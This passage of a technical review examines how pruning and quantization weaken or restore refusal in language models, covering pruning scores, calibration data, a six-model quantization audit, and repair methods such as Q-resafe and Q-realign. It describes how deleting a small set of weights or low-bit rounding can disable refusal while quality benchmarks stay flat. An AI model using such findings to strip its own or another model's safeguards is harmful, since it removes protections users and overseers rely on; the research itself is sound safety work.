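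However, pruning selects neurons by score, not at random. If a score makes critical neurons $b$ times as likely to be removed as other neurons, pruning removes a share $br$ of the critical neurons. With $r = 0.3$ and $b = 2$, that share is 60 percent, and the probability of failure in the middle column rises from 15 to 83 percent. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, expect such a bias in scores based on ordinary tasks, because safety-critical weights contribute little to those tasks.

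The overlap Wei and colleagues measured does not establish this. About half of the top 5 percent of refusal weights in Llama 2 were also in the top 5 percent for ordinary answers, and a task-based score would keep those. The others could be anywhere in the remaining 95 percent. If they were spread evenly, pruning half the model would remove 53 percent (50/95) of them, or about a quarter of all the top refusal weights, compared with half under random pruning. A task-based score would then protect refusal on balance, as probe pruning seems to have done. Task-based pruning becomes dangerous if the refusal weights that ordinary answers don't need are concentrated near the bottom of the ranking.

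### The effect of the pruning score and calibration data

The bias is evidently real in some models. Li and colleagues used three scores to choose which half of the weights to remove from Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. Task ability is the average of two benchmarks on understanding images and documents.

| | Unsafe responses | Task ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 1.9% | 90.8 |
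| SparseGPT | 3.1% | 87.3 |
| SNIP | 6.4% | 88.7 |
| Wanda | 14.5% | 88.6 |

Pruning with Wanda raised unsafe responses more than sevenfold while lowering task ability by two points, the kind of selective loss that the sparse-parameter findings suggest is possible. SparseGPT removed as many weights but did little harm to refusal. Restoring about two in every million of the weights that Wanda had deleted lowered the unsafe-response rate to 11.0 percent, so deleting those few weights caused over a quarter of the increase. In the five other vision-language models, Wanda raised unsafe responses by about 3 to 15 percentage points but also lowered task ability by 5 to 10 points, so the loss was less selective.

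Calibration data can also introduce a bias. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of two language models, calibrating once on ordinary Alpaca instructions and once on refusals of harmful requests. They tested the models on 100 AdvBench requests, plain and with adversarial suffixes, and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe.

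| | Llama 2 7B, plain | Llama 2 7B, suffixes | Llama 3 8B, plain | Llama 3 8B, suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 16% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Calibrated on ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | 4% | 13% |
| Calibrated on refusals | 17% | 13% | 1% | 4% |

Even with half of the weights removed, the models showed hardly any damage on plain requests. The damage appeared when the suffixes were added, and calibrating on refusals prevented most of it. This agrees with the earlier finding that deleting the weights least relevant to refusal can slightly improve safety. The damage also depended on the score used to choose which weights to remove. When Chhabra and Khalili simply removed the smallest weights from Llama 2, unsafe answers to plain requests rose to 60 percent. In all the pruned models they examined, a single direction in the activations still controlled refusal, so pruning appears to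 have weakened the existing mechanism without destroying it.

Light pruning can make a model refuse more harmful requests. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to remove 10, 20 or 30 percent of the attention weights from Llama 2 7B chat, then tested it on 2,250 jailbreak prompts. Refusals increased up to 20 percent pruning, which lowered the MMLU score only from 48.3 to 47.5. At 30 percent, the model refused less often than the original. Mistral 7B, which refused few of these prompts before pruning, did not improve. The researchers suggest that pruning makes a model less easily distracted by the story around a harmful request. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one model.

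### Weights that harmful answers depend on

Refusing is only one way for a model to avoid giving a harmful answer. It might also be unable to write one. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that this ability, too, depends on very few weights. The researchers collected harmful answers from copies of the models with refusal disabled, and scored each weight with a signed version of SNIP:

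$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\, W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right]$$

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of this score. A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.8 scores −0.40, so removing it raises the loss on harmful answers by about 0.40 and makes them less likely. The ordinary SNIP score takes absolute values, so it would give the same rank to a weight scoring +0.40, whose removal would make harmful answers more likely. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered for ordinary answers. They removed 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of each model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama 3.1 8B.

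The deletion made harmful answers much rarer under every jailbreak the team reports for the pruned models, though the size of the drop varied. Llama's average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.001 when a translated request was combined with a role-playing prompt, but only from 0.43 to 0.24 when hundreds of invented exchanges preceded the request.

Some of this improvement came from the models refusing more often, so the researchers also tested the pruned models with refusal disabled and the first words of a harmful answer supplied. For each model, they tried many pruning levels and recorded the largest reduction in harm achieved while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell by no more than 5 or 10 points.

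| Refusal disabled | Harm score before pruning | Reduction, at most 5 points lost | Reduction, at most 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 82% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 95% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.66 | 91% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 12% | 40% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 39% | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | 0.64 | 83% | 94% |

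The Llama and Qwen models could no longer write most harmful answers, even when nothing made them refuse, and they often produced incoherent text. The percentages are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the best settings using requests from the same collection it had used for scoring.

The Mistral and OLMo rows suggest that safety training concentrates harmful generation in fewer weights. Mistral's chat model learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and the researchers could not separate its harmful answers from its other abilities. OLMo's developers published its intermediate stages, and the separation became clear only with preference training. Pruning also reduced harm more in chat models than in base models. When only the opening words were supplied, it lowered harm by 48 percent in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 92 percent in the chat version,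 while accuracy fell by at most 5 points. But chat models also receive more training of every kind, so it would take a controlled experiment to show that safety training is the cause.

Different kinds of harmful output depend on the same weights. Deleting weights chosen using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even after the team excluded requests that belonged to both malware and the category being tested. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size had no effect, but that is a weak control because losing 80,000 random weights out of 8 billion would hardly affect a model. In a better control, deleting the next weights on the list reduced harmful output less, especially with refusal disabled.

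The pruned models kept most of their ability on 17 benchmarks, but Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2 to 70 percent. The Qwen models still answered these questions but often began with an apology, and the standard benchmarks would not have detected either change.

Two of the study's results bear on ordinary pruning. Dependence on few weights does not seem to be enough to make a behaviour fragile. If it were, pruned models should also lose the ability to write harmful answers, but unsafe responses usually rose in the experiments with Wanda. The researchers also disabled refusal in Llama 3.1 8B by deleting either of two sets of weights, one about 2,600 times larger than the other, that had only 0.02 percent of their members in common. Very different deletions can therefore break refusal, a possibility that the comparison of ten request collections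 had left open.

### Removing 3 percent of Mistral

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, removed a far larger share of a model for a similar purpose. "Tickets" refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can perform its task on their own. They collected 32 unsafe and 32 safe answers from Mistral 7B, calculated a Wanda score for every weight on each set using only the answer tokens, and divided the unsafe score by the safe one. At each step they removed 10 percent of the weights in the matrix with the highest combined ratio and recalculated the scores, stopping when they had removed 3 percent of the model. They used both a greedy search, which follows one sequence of deletions, and a beam search, which compares several.

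| | Unsafe responses | False refusals | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3 percent from every matrix at once | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Step by step, greedy search | 1.7% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Step by step, beam search | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Long safety prompt, no pruning | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |

Spreading the same amount of pruning evenly across the model ruined its answers and still left half of the unsafe responses. Ranking weights by the ratio of two Wanda scores may help explain this. Both scores include the weight's size, which nearly cancels in the ratio. The ranking then depends on which inputs are more active during unsafe answers, so large weights are as likely to be pruned as small ones.

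The step-by-step versions worked much better, but much of the gain came from refusing more. False refusals doubled, and the share of HarmBench requests that the model refused rose from 56 to 93 percent. Si and colleagues did not test the pruned models with refusal disabled, so it is unclear whether these models also became less able to write harmful text. The safety prompt in the last row did slightly better on answer quality and stopped every unsafe response, but it led to more false refusals, and answers took about three times as long. In one other model, a Llama 3 variant whose refusals had been weakened by further training, pruning improved the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Unsafe responses fell from 20.2 to 3.7 percent and false refusals from 43.0 to 24.3 percent.

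The beam search pruned 27 matrices in Mistral 7B, 18 in attention blocks and 9 in feed-forward blocks, and all of them write directly to the residual stream. Karamat and Chamon found that refusal in Llama 2 was most sensitive to deletions in the feed-forward matrices that write to this stream. Probe pruning removes channels from both the attention and the feed-forward matrices that write to it. Pruning these matrices can evidently raise or lower the unsafe-response rate, depending on which weights are removed.

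## An audit of six models across quantization formats

Engineers may skip a separate safety test if they find that a quantized model still answers well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether good answers are enough evidence that the model is still safe.

### Quality and refusal on the same grid

The audit has 51 rows, each for one model in one format. The six models have 1 to 7 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Forty rows use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, at seven levels from 16 bits down to Q2_K. The digit in a name like Q5_K_M gives the approximate number of bits per weight. The other eleven rows are 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ. AWQ rescales the weights that receive the largest inputs so rounding affects them less. GPTQ rounds the weights of a matrix in sequence and adjusts the remaining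 ones to offset the error so far.

Every build answered 735 prompts for quality and 468 for safety. The main quality measure, BERTScore, compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference text. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions that test for false beliefs and social bias. Kadadekar counted refusals with both a phrase search and a language model judge.

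He calls a build a hidden danger if its quality stays within 2 points of the baseline while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this definition, including seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. Mistral 7B at Q2_K narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
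| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

All these changes in refusal are multiples of 1/220, which suggests each rate comes from 220 requests. A drop of 12.3 points would then be 27 fewer refusals, or about two and a half standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent. Most of the changes in the table are unlikely to be due to chance.

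The next table gives the largest change in refusal for each format according to the judge model, and the number of builds that the audit's full set of checks rejected.

| Format | Largest change in judged refusal | Builds rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.6 points | 0 of 4 |
| Q6_K | 1.8 points | 0 of 6 |
| Q5_K_M | 2.7 points | 0 of 6 |
| Q4_K_M | 2.7 points | 1 of 6 |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 points | 1 of 6 |
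| Q2_K | 16.4 points | 3 of 6 |
| AWQ | 56.8 points | 4 of 5 |
| GPTQ | 51.4 points | 5 of 6 |

The two tables evidently count refusals differently. By the judge's count, no GPTQ build changed by more than 51.4 points, so the 68.2 in the first table probably comes from the phrase search. The two counts can be far apart, and for Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M they differed by 65 points. The choice of count also affects which builds qualify as hidden dangers. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S would not meet the 10-point rule. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed the category of none of the ten builds. The contrast between formats remains on the judge's count alone, at more than 50 points against 2.7.

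### Why a quality check cannot replace a refusal test

A quality check could replace a safety check only if quality and safety moved together in every model. Kadadekar tested 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, correlating each pair across the formats within each model. Every pair correlated positively in at least one model and negatively in at least one other. BERTScore, for instance, correlated positively with refusal in three models and negatively in the other three.

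Suppose that refusal drops by 15 points in two models, but quality falls by 3 points in one and rises by 3 in the other. An engineer who rejects any build that loses quality would reject the first and accept the second. No other quality cut-off would work for both models, because lower refusal accompanies lower quality in one and higher quality in the other. A correlation pooled over all six models can hide this conflict, so an engineer who looked only at that figure might trust the rule.

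The sign changes are weaker evidence than they seem, even though they occur in 36 out of 36 pairings. Each correlation comes from about seven formats. If quality and refusal were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would have the same sign only once in 32 times. About 35 of the 36 pairings would therefore have mixed signs by chance. The result shows that no reliable relationship exists on this grid, but not that the relationship reverses from model to model. Kadadekar acknowledges that the individual correlations have little statistical power and bases his argument on the hidden-danger builds.

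### How well the audit isolates rounding

BERTScore rose by more than 8 points for both 4-bit builds of Llama 3.2 1B. Rounding a 1-billion-parameter model's weights to 4 bits does not improve it, so the answers more likely changed in style or length, which brought them closer to the reference texts. If so, BERTScore would not reflect a real loss of ability. Kadadekar also ran MMLU and a science test but does not list their scores for the hidden-danger builds, so a broader decline remains possible.

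The rule also counts any rise in BERTScore as stable quality. If "within 2 points" applied in both directions, four of the nine builds would no longer qualify, including the three whose refusal fell the most. In the other five, refusal fell by 12 to 23 points. The most convincing cases are the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B, whose quality scores barely changed while refusal fell by more than 20 points.

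Another possible cause is the software. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in other programs. The 51 rows apparently include only one baseline per model, so a difference in how two programs format a conversation could look like an effect of rounding. AWQ and GPTQ round weights differently, but within each model they produced similar changes in quality and refusal. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, BERTScore rose by 8.3 points with one and 8.5 with the other. A shared cause outside the rounding would explain that similarity, although two 4-bit methods could also do similar damage. Running a 16-bit copy of each model in the same programs would show whether the software caused the changes. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) also points out that neither this audit nor earlier ones compared rounding with a different error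 of equal size.

The largest models audited have about 7 billion parameters, and small models may have less redundancy to absorb rounding errors. Even within this range, the losses under AWQ and GPTQ shrank from over 60 points in Llama 3.2 1B to about 22 in the 3B version. Judging by the rejection counts, only the Qwen2.5 7B builds passed under AWQ and GPTQ.

### Looking for the failure inside the models

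If refusal depends on a few neurons, rounding might disable it by damaging them. Kadadekar looked for signs of this in the AWQ and GPTQ builds. In each layer he tested, he labelled as safety-associated the 5 percent of neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. On average, these neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but the ratio did not differ detectably between the hidden-danger builds and the rest (p = 0.98).

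So heavier damage to these neurons does not by itself explain why some builds stop refusing, but the comparison had little chance of detecting such a link. Seven of the eleven builds were hidden dangers, and two more, from Qwen2.5 1.5B, had lost both refusal and quality. That left only the two Qwen2.5 7B builds as evidence of how much error a model can have and still refuse.

The label is also loose, because Kadadekar chose neurons by their activity and did not delete them to see whether refusal failed. The 5 percent he chose is about ten times the share that Zhao and colleagues removed to disable refusal in other models, and an average over so many neurons could hide severe damage to a few. The experiment neither supports nor refutes the idea that rounding damages a sparse set of neurons.

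The refusal direction hardly changed. In every build, its cosine similarity to the direction in the 16-bit model stayed above 0.97, an angle of at most 14 degrees. Chhabra and Khalili had also found that 8-bit and AWQ quantization preserve the direction. Even the builds that answered most of the harmful requests therefore still separated harmful from harmless prompts along nearly the same line. This suggests that they still represented the harm but no longer converted it into a refusal. Cosine similarity ignores length, though. If harmful prompts moved the activations only half as far along the direction, the similarity would still be 1, and the signal might be too weak to cause a refusal. Kadadekar proposes testing the size of the signal next.

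The wording of the refusals was more informative. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals that began with the most common opening fell by 34 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. This fits the evidence that refusal in many chat models depends on a few stock opening words. Kadadekar combined four such features into an index that flagged all ten problem builds and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized builds. Some of this success is automatic, because one feature divides the number of distinct openings by the number of refusals, so it can rise simply because the model refuses less often. Five openings among 100 refusals give 5 percent, and the same five among 20 refusals give 25 percent. Calculating the index also requires the model's answers to harmful requests, which an engineer could use to measure refusal directly.

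### Four other methods on two models

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compares AWQ with three other methods. QUIK leaves the most sensitive parts of a matrix unrounded. QuIP# first mixes the weights so that none is unusually large, then rounds them in groups. AQLM replaces each group of weights with a sum of entries from a learned codebook. The team put 1,067 difficult safety questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A judge model, which agreed with human raters on 92 percent of answers, scored the replies. The table also shows the share of correct answers on HotPotQA, a test of factual questions with supporting documents.

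| | Llama, safe answers | Llama, correct answers | Mistral, safe answers | Mistral, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1% | 68.4% | 84.8% | 71.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 67.2% | 83.1% | 70.8% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 51.9% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 66.6% | 79.5% | 69.8% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 67.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 68.6% |

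QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Its damage to Mistral was general, as factual accuracy also fell by 20 points. QuIP# reduced safety much more than accuracy. Llama lost almost 9 points of safety and less than 2 of accuracy at 4 bits, and Mistral lost about 15 points of safety and 3 of accuracy at 2 bits. Using more bits did not always make a model safer, since Llama gave more safe answers with AQLM at 2 bits than with QuIP# at 4.

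AWQ did much less harm here than in Kadadekar's audit. It lowered Mistral 7B's share of safe answers by 1.7 points, while the refusal rate in his build of a Mistral 7B model fell by 15.9 points. The questions and scoring differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast makes it doubtful that AWQ inherently removes refusal.

A drop in the share of safe answers can partly reflect broken output. Five linguists rated answers from several Llama builds and could label gibberish or repetitive answers as errors. With QuIP# at 2 bits, the share of safe answers fell by 11.8 points, but the share of unsafe answers rose by only 6.1. Errors made up most of the remaining 5.7 points.

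### Retraining part of a quantized model

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, repair a model after quantization. They give the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one, and treat the original's answer as better. They then train the quantized model on these pairs. With $y_w$ for the original's answer, $y_l$ for the quantized model's answer, and $\pi_{Q^0}$ and $\pi_Q$ for the probabilities that the quantized model gives an answer before and after the repair, the loss is:

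$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{Q^0}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{Q^0}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls as the original model's answer becomes more likely relative to the quantized model's own. Training changes only the weights with the highest SNIP scores, which the method recalculates from time to time, and it rounds the changes to the same low precision as the model.

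Q-resafe varied the share of weights that training could change in a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B chat. The original model gave unsafe responses 0.3 percent of the time.

| Share of weights trained | Unsafe responses | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20 percent | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40 percent | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60 percent | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100 percent | 1.6% | 2.1 |

A near-complete repair required changing about 60 percent of the weights, far more than the 3 percent whose removal disabled refusal in the same model. Both numbers can be right, because a repair must compensate for errors spread over the whole model. Still, the result gives little reason to think that fixing a small safety-critical set is enough. Selecting weights mainly saved time. In a separate comparison, Q-resafe and ordinary preference training both reached 2.4 percent, but Q-resafe took 1.2 GPU hours and preference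 training took 3.8. The team did not test a random selection of weights of the same size.

Fine-tuning probably contributed to the 42.2 percent, along with rounding. The starting model appears to come from QLoRA, which also fine-tunes on harmless conversations, and such training can weaken refusal by itself. AWQ involves no fine-tuning, but the team tested it with sampling settings altered to elicit unsafe answers. The 16-bit Llama model already failed on 18 to 30 percent of requests in that test, and the 4-bit AWQ version failed on 30 to 42 percent.

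For AWQ, the team skipped the training, kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4. This method brought the unsafe-response rate back to within about 1 point of the 16-bit model's under every sampling setting. The result is the most direct evidence that protecting selected weights from rounding can preserve refusal. However, the method may give up most of the memory saved by quantization. If the team's default share of 60 percent applied here, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight.

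### Adding safety to the rounding objective

Most quantization methods try to reproduce the original model's outputs on ordinary text, so a build can score well on their objective after losing refusals. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed the objective. Their method builds on the fact that a matrix $T$ and its inverse can be inserted between weights and inputs without altering the result:

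$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

The two factors round differently from $W$ and $X$, so a well-chosen $T$ can reduce the damage. The team trains $T$ to pull the quantized model's predictions $p_Q$ towards those of the chat model, $p_{\mathrm{chat}}$, and push them away from those of the base model, $p_{\mathrm{base}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = D(p_{\mathrm{chat}} \,\Vert\, p_Q) - \alpha\, D(p_{\mathrm{base}} \,\Vert\, p_Q)$$

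$D$ is the divergence between two distributions. The pull uses the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability, and the push uses the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.75.

The loss can improve when the quantized model refuses more often than the chat model, although the paper argues that the best possible $p_Q$ equals the chat model's. In an invented case with two possible openings, a refusal and a compliant one, the chat model refuses with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.3. The loss is −0.77 if the quantized model matches the chat model exactly, and it improves to −1.82 if the quantized model refuses with probability 0.99. Minimizing the loss could therefore make a model more prone to refuse than the original, and only measuring the false-refusal rate would reveal this.

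Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench with both weights and activations at 4 bits, about halfway between the best competing method (57.5) and the 16-bit model (62.6). The gains over the best competing method were smaller for Llama 2 7B (49.7 against 48.9) and Qwen2 7B (66.8 against 66.5). Three smaller values of $\alpha$ gave Llama 3.1 8B scores between 58.1 and 58.7, so its score of 60.1 depends partly on the value of $\alpha$, which the team chose using the same benchmark.

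SafetyBench is a poor test of refusal because it consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B and on a copy with its refusal direction removed. Both scored 73.9, although the copy's share of safe answers to open questions was 30 points lower. Wee and colleagues also measured unsafe responses to AdvBench requests in Qwen2 7B, where their method did best. This is their only direct evidence about refusal. Their calibration text came from Wikipedia articles, so the push reflects chat training in general rather than refusal specifically.

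### Using quantization to restore refusal

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, start with a model that has already lost refusals through fine-tuning, and use quantization to bring them back. They first train a probe on each layer of the original chat model to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Then they quantize the fine-tuned model, adjusting only how the method scales activations and weights and where it clips large weights. For harmless prompts, the adjustment keeps each layer's output close to what it was. For harmful prompts, it minimizes this loss, where $\hat{h}$ is the rounded activation and $w$ and $b$ belong to the probe:

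$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(w^{\top}\hat{h} + b)}\right)$$

A harmful prompt that the probe scores at −2, on the harmless side, has a loss of 2.13. At +2 the loss is 0.13, so training moves the activation across the boundary.

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on Alpaca instructions with 10 percent replaced by harmful examples, which raised the model's unsafe-response rate to 44.2 percent.

| | Unsafe responses | MMLU |
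|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, not quantized | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | 47.8% |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 13.6% | 45.4% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 2.9% | 28.4% |

In the last row, the model scored barely above guessing and wrote incoherent answers, so that result is not a success. The repair also worked at 8 bits in Gemma 2 9B, where unsafe responses fell from 67.1 to 4.0 percent, and in Qwen2.5 7B, where they fell from 60.4 to 5.8 percent. The repair took 1.4 GPU hours for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

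These results make it less likely that the number of bits alone determines whether a quantized model refuses, since the choice of scales and clipping points can greatly change how often it refuses. They also suggest that the separation between harmful and harmless activations helps cause refusal. But the calibration set contained 150 harmful prompts and only 50 harmless ones, and Tan and colleagues did not measure false refusals. The studies of the other two repairs did not measure them either, so some of the recovered safety may come from models refusing too much.

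## Testing whether 4-bit rounding is more than noise

The loss of refusal in Kadadekar's 4-bit builds could come from the particular rounding errors, or any equally large change to the weights could cause it. The second explanation is plausible because refusal often depends on the first few tokens of a reply. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya tested both explanations on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya pre-registered the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

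### Two settings and a paired test

The prefilled test measures how readily a model continues a harmful reply that has already begun. Kaya gave every build of a model the same first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. In the jailbreak test, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 WildJailbreak prompts. Kaya had reserved these for the final test and used 200 others for earlier exploration.

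A judge model read each request and reply and decided whether the reply's content fulfilled the request. A phrase search would not have worked in the prefilled test, because it relies on the reply's opening words, which Kaya had supplied. The main 4-bit format was the default of mlx-lm, a program for running language models on Apple computers. This format handles weights in groups of 64 and rounds each one to the nearest available value.

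Both builds in a comparison answered the same $n$ prompts. With $b$ for the number of prompts on which only the original complied, and $c$ for the number on which only the quantized build did:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

For the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B in the prefilled test, $b$ was 33 and $c$ was 68, so the shift was 6.2 percentage points and the churn was 18.0 percent. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of the 101 changed labels were equally likely to go either way. Prompts on which the two builds agree don't affect the result.

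### Labels that change without a shift

Kaya first measured how much the labels change without any important change to the model. Running the same weights twice gave identical text. An 8-bit build assigns almost the same likelihood to reference text as the original, so its refusal rate should also be nearly the same. Yet in the prefilled test, at most 35 percent of the 8-bit replies matched the original's token for token, and the label changed on 9.6 percent of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1 percent for Llama and 3.0 percent for Qwen3-4B. These changes nearly cancelled out, leaving net shifts between −1.2 and +0.7 points, none detectably different from zero.

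Many prefilled replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so one different token early on can change the rest of the reply. A single prompt that a model refused before quantization and answers afterward is therefore poor evidence of damage. Quantizing Llama to 4 bits, for example, changed the label on 104 of the 562 prompts, 52 in each direction.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from the scores. In the most extreme case, 4-bit rounding changed 3.99 percent of a model's choices between two answers but moved its accuracy by only 0.03 points.

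A model's decisions can change for reasons other than rounding. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave 2,400 questions to two models that choose from a fixed list of options. They restarted the server, switched to another program, changed how many requests ran together, and swapped the low-level code for some of the layers. Each change altered between 0 and 0.92 percent of decisions, while 4-bit rounding altered 3.5 to 5.8 percent. Restarting one type of 4-bit build changed 20 decisions in one model and 22 in the other, about as many as rounding to 8 bits in llama.cpp did (21 and 25). Chat models may vary more, because one different token can change the rest of a reply.

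### Two shifts in opposite directions

The next table gives the shifts for the default 4-bit builds in percentage points. The look-alikes are harmless WildJailbreak requests written like jailbreaks.

| | Compliance, prefilled | Compliance, jailbreaks | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
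| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

Only two of the compliance shifts were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of continuing harmful replies rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent, and Llama's rate of complying with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. Qwen3-4B had complied 10 percentage points more often on the 200 exploratory prompts, but most of that increase disappeared on the new prompts.

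Kaya also labelled pairs of prefilled replies without knowing which build had produced each one. By these labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was +19.4 points, three times the judge's figure. Replies stopped after 128 tokens, many just as the model was starting to comply. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, while the judge tended to do so only when the harmful content itself appeared.

The larger figure, 19.4 points, is much less certain, with a 95 percent interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge had given the two builds different labels, but these account for only 4.4 points. The other 15 come from a sample of 50 pairs. Half of that sample represents 393 prompts on which the judge found neither reply harmful, so a single pair in that half can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The human labels strongly support the direction of the shift but don't measure its size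 precisely.

Llama's build seems to have become more cautious about requests phrased like jailbreaks, whatever their purpose, rather than better at recognizing harmful ones. It also refused 15.2 percent of the harmless look-alikes, compared with 9.5 percent for the original, while its false refusals on XSTest's plainly worded requests barely changed. This explanation is tentative because Kaya had not registered the look-alike comparison, which rests on only 22 changed labels. The effect also depends on how the reply begins, since Llama's shift nearly vanished (−1.3 points) when Kaya started the replies to the same jailbreak prompts with a generic compliant phrase.

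### Errors of the same size

According to *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, quantization adds roughly zero-mean noise to the margin by which a model prefers one choice over another, which flips decisions with thin margins. Such noise can change a refusal rate even though it has no consistent direction. Suppose a model narrowly refuses 100 requests and narrowly complies with 20. Noise that flips 30 percent of both groups produces 30 new compliant answers and 6 new refusals, so compliance rises by 24 requests. Any other noise of the same size would have about the same effect, so the direction of the shift would depend on the model rather than on the particular noise.

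To test this, Kaya calculated the rounding error of every matrix, where $Q(W)$ is the matrix after rounding:

$$E = Q(W) - W$$

Kaya then built 16-bit models with weights $W + aE$. Setting $a = 1$ reproduces the quantized model, while $a = -1$ moves every weight equally far in the opposite direction. Setting $a = 0.5$ halves the errors, and $a = 2$ doubles them. In other models, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights or replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same overall size in each row. Here is the calculation for the four invented weights from the rounding example in the background section.

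| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight, $W$ | −0.64 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rounding error, $E$ | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Quantized, $W + E$ | −0.64 | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Mirror image, $W - E$ | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| One possible shuffle | −0.66 | 0.31 | −0.08 | 0.03 |

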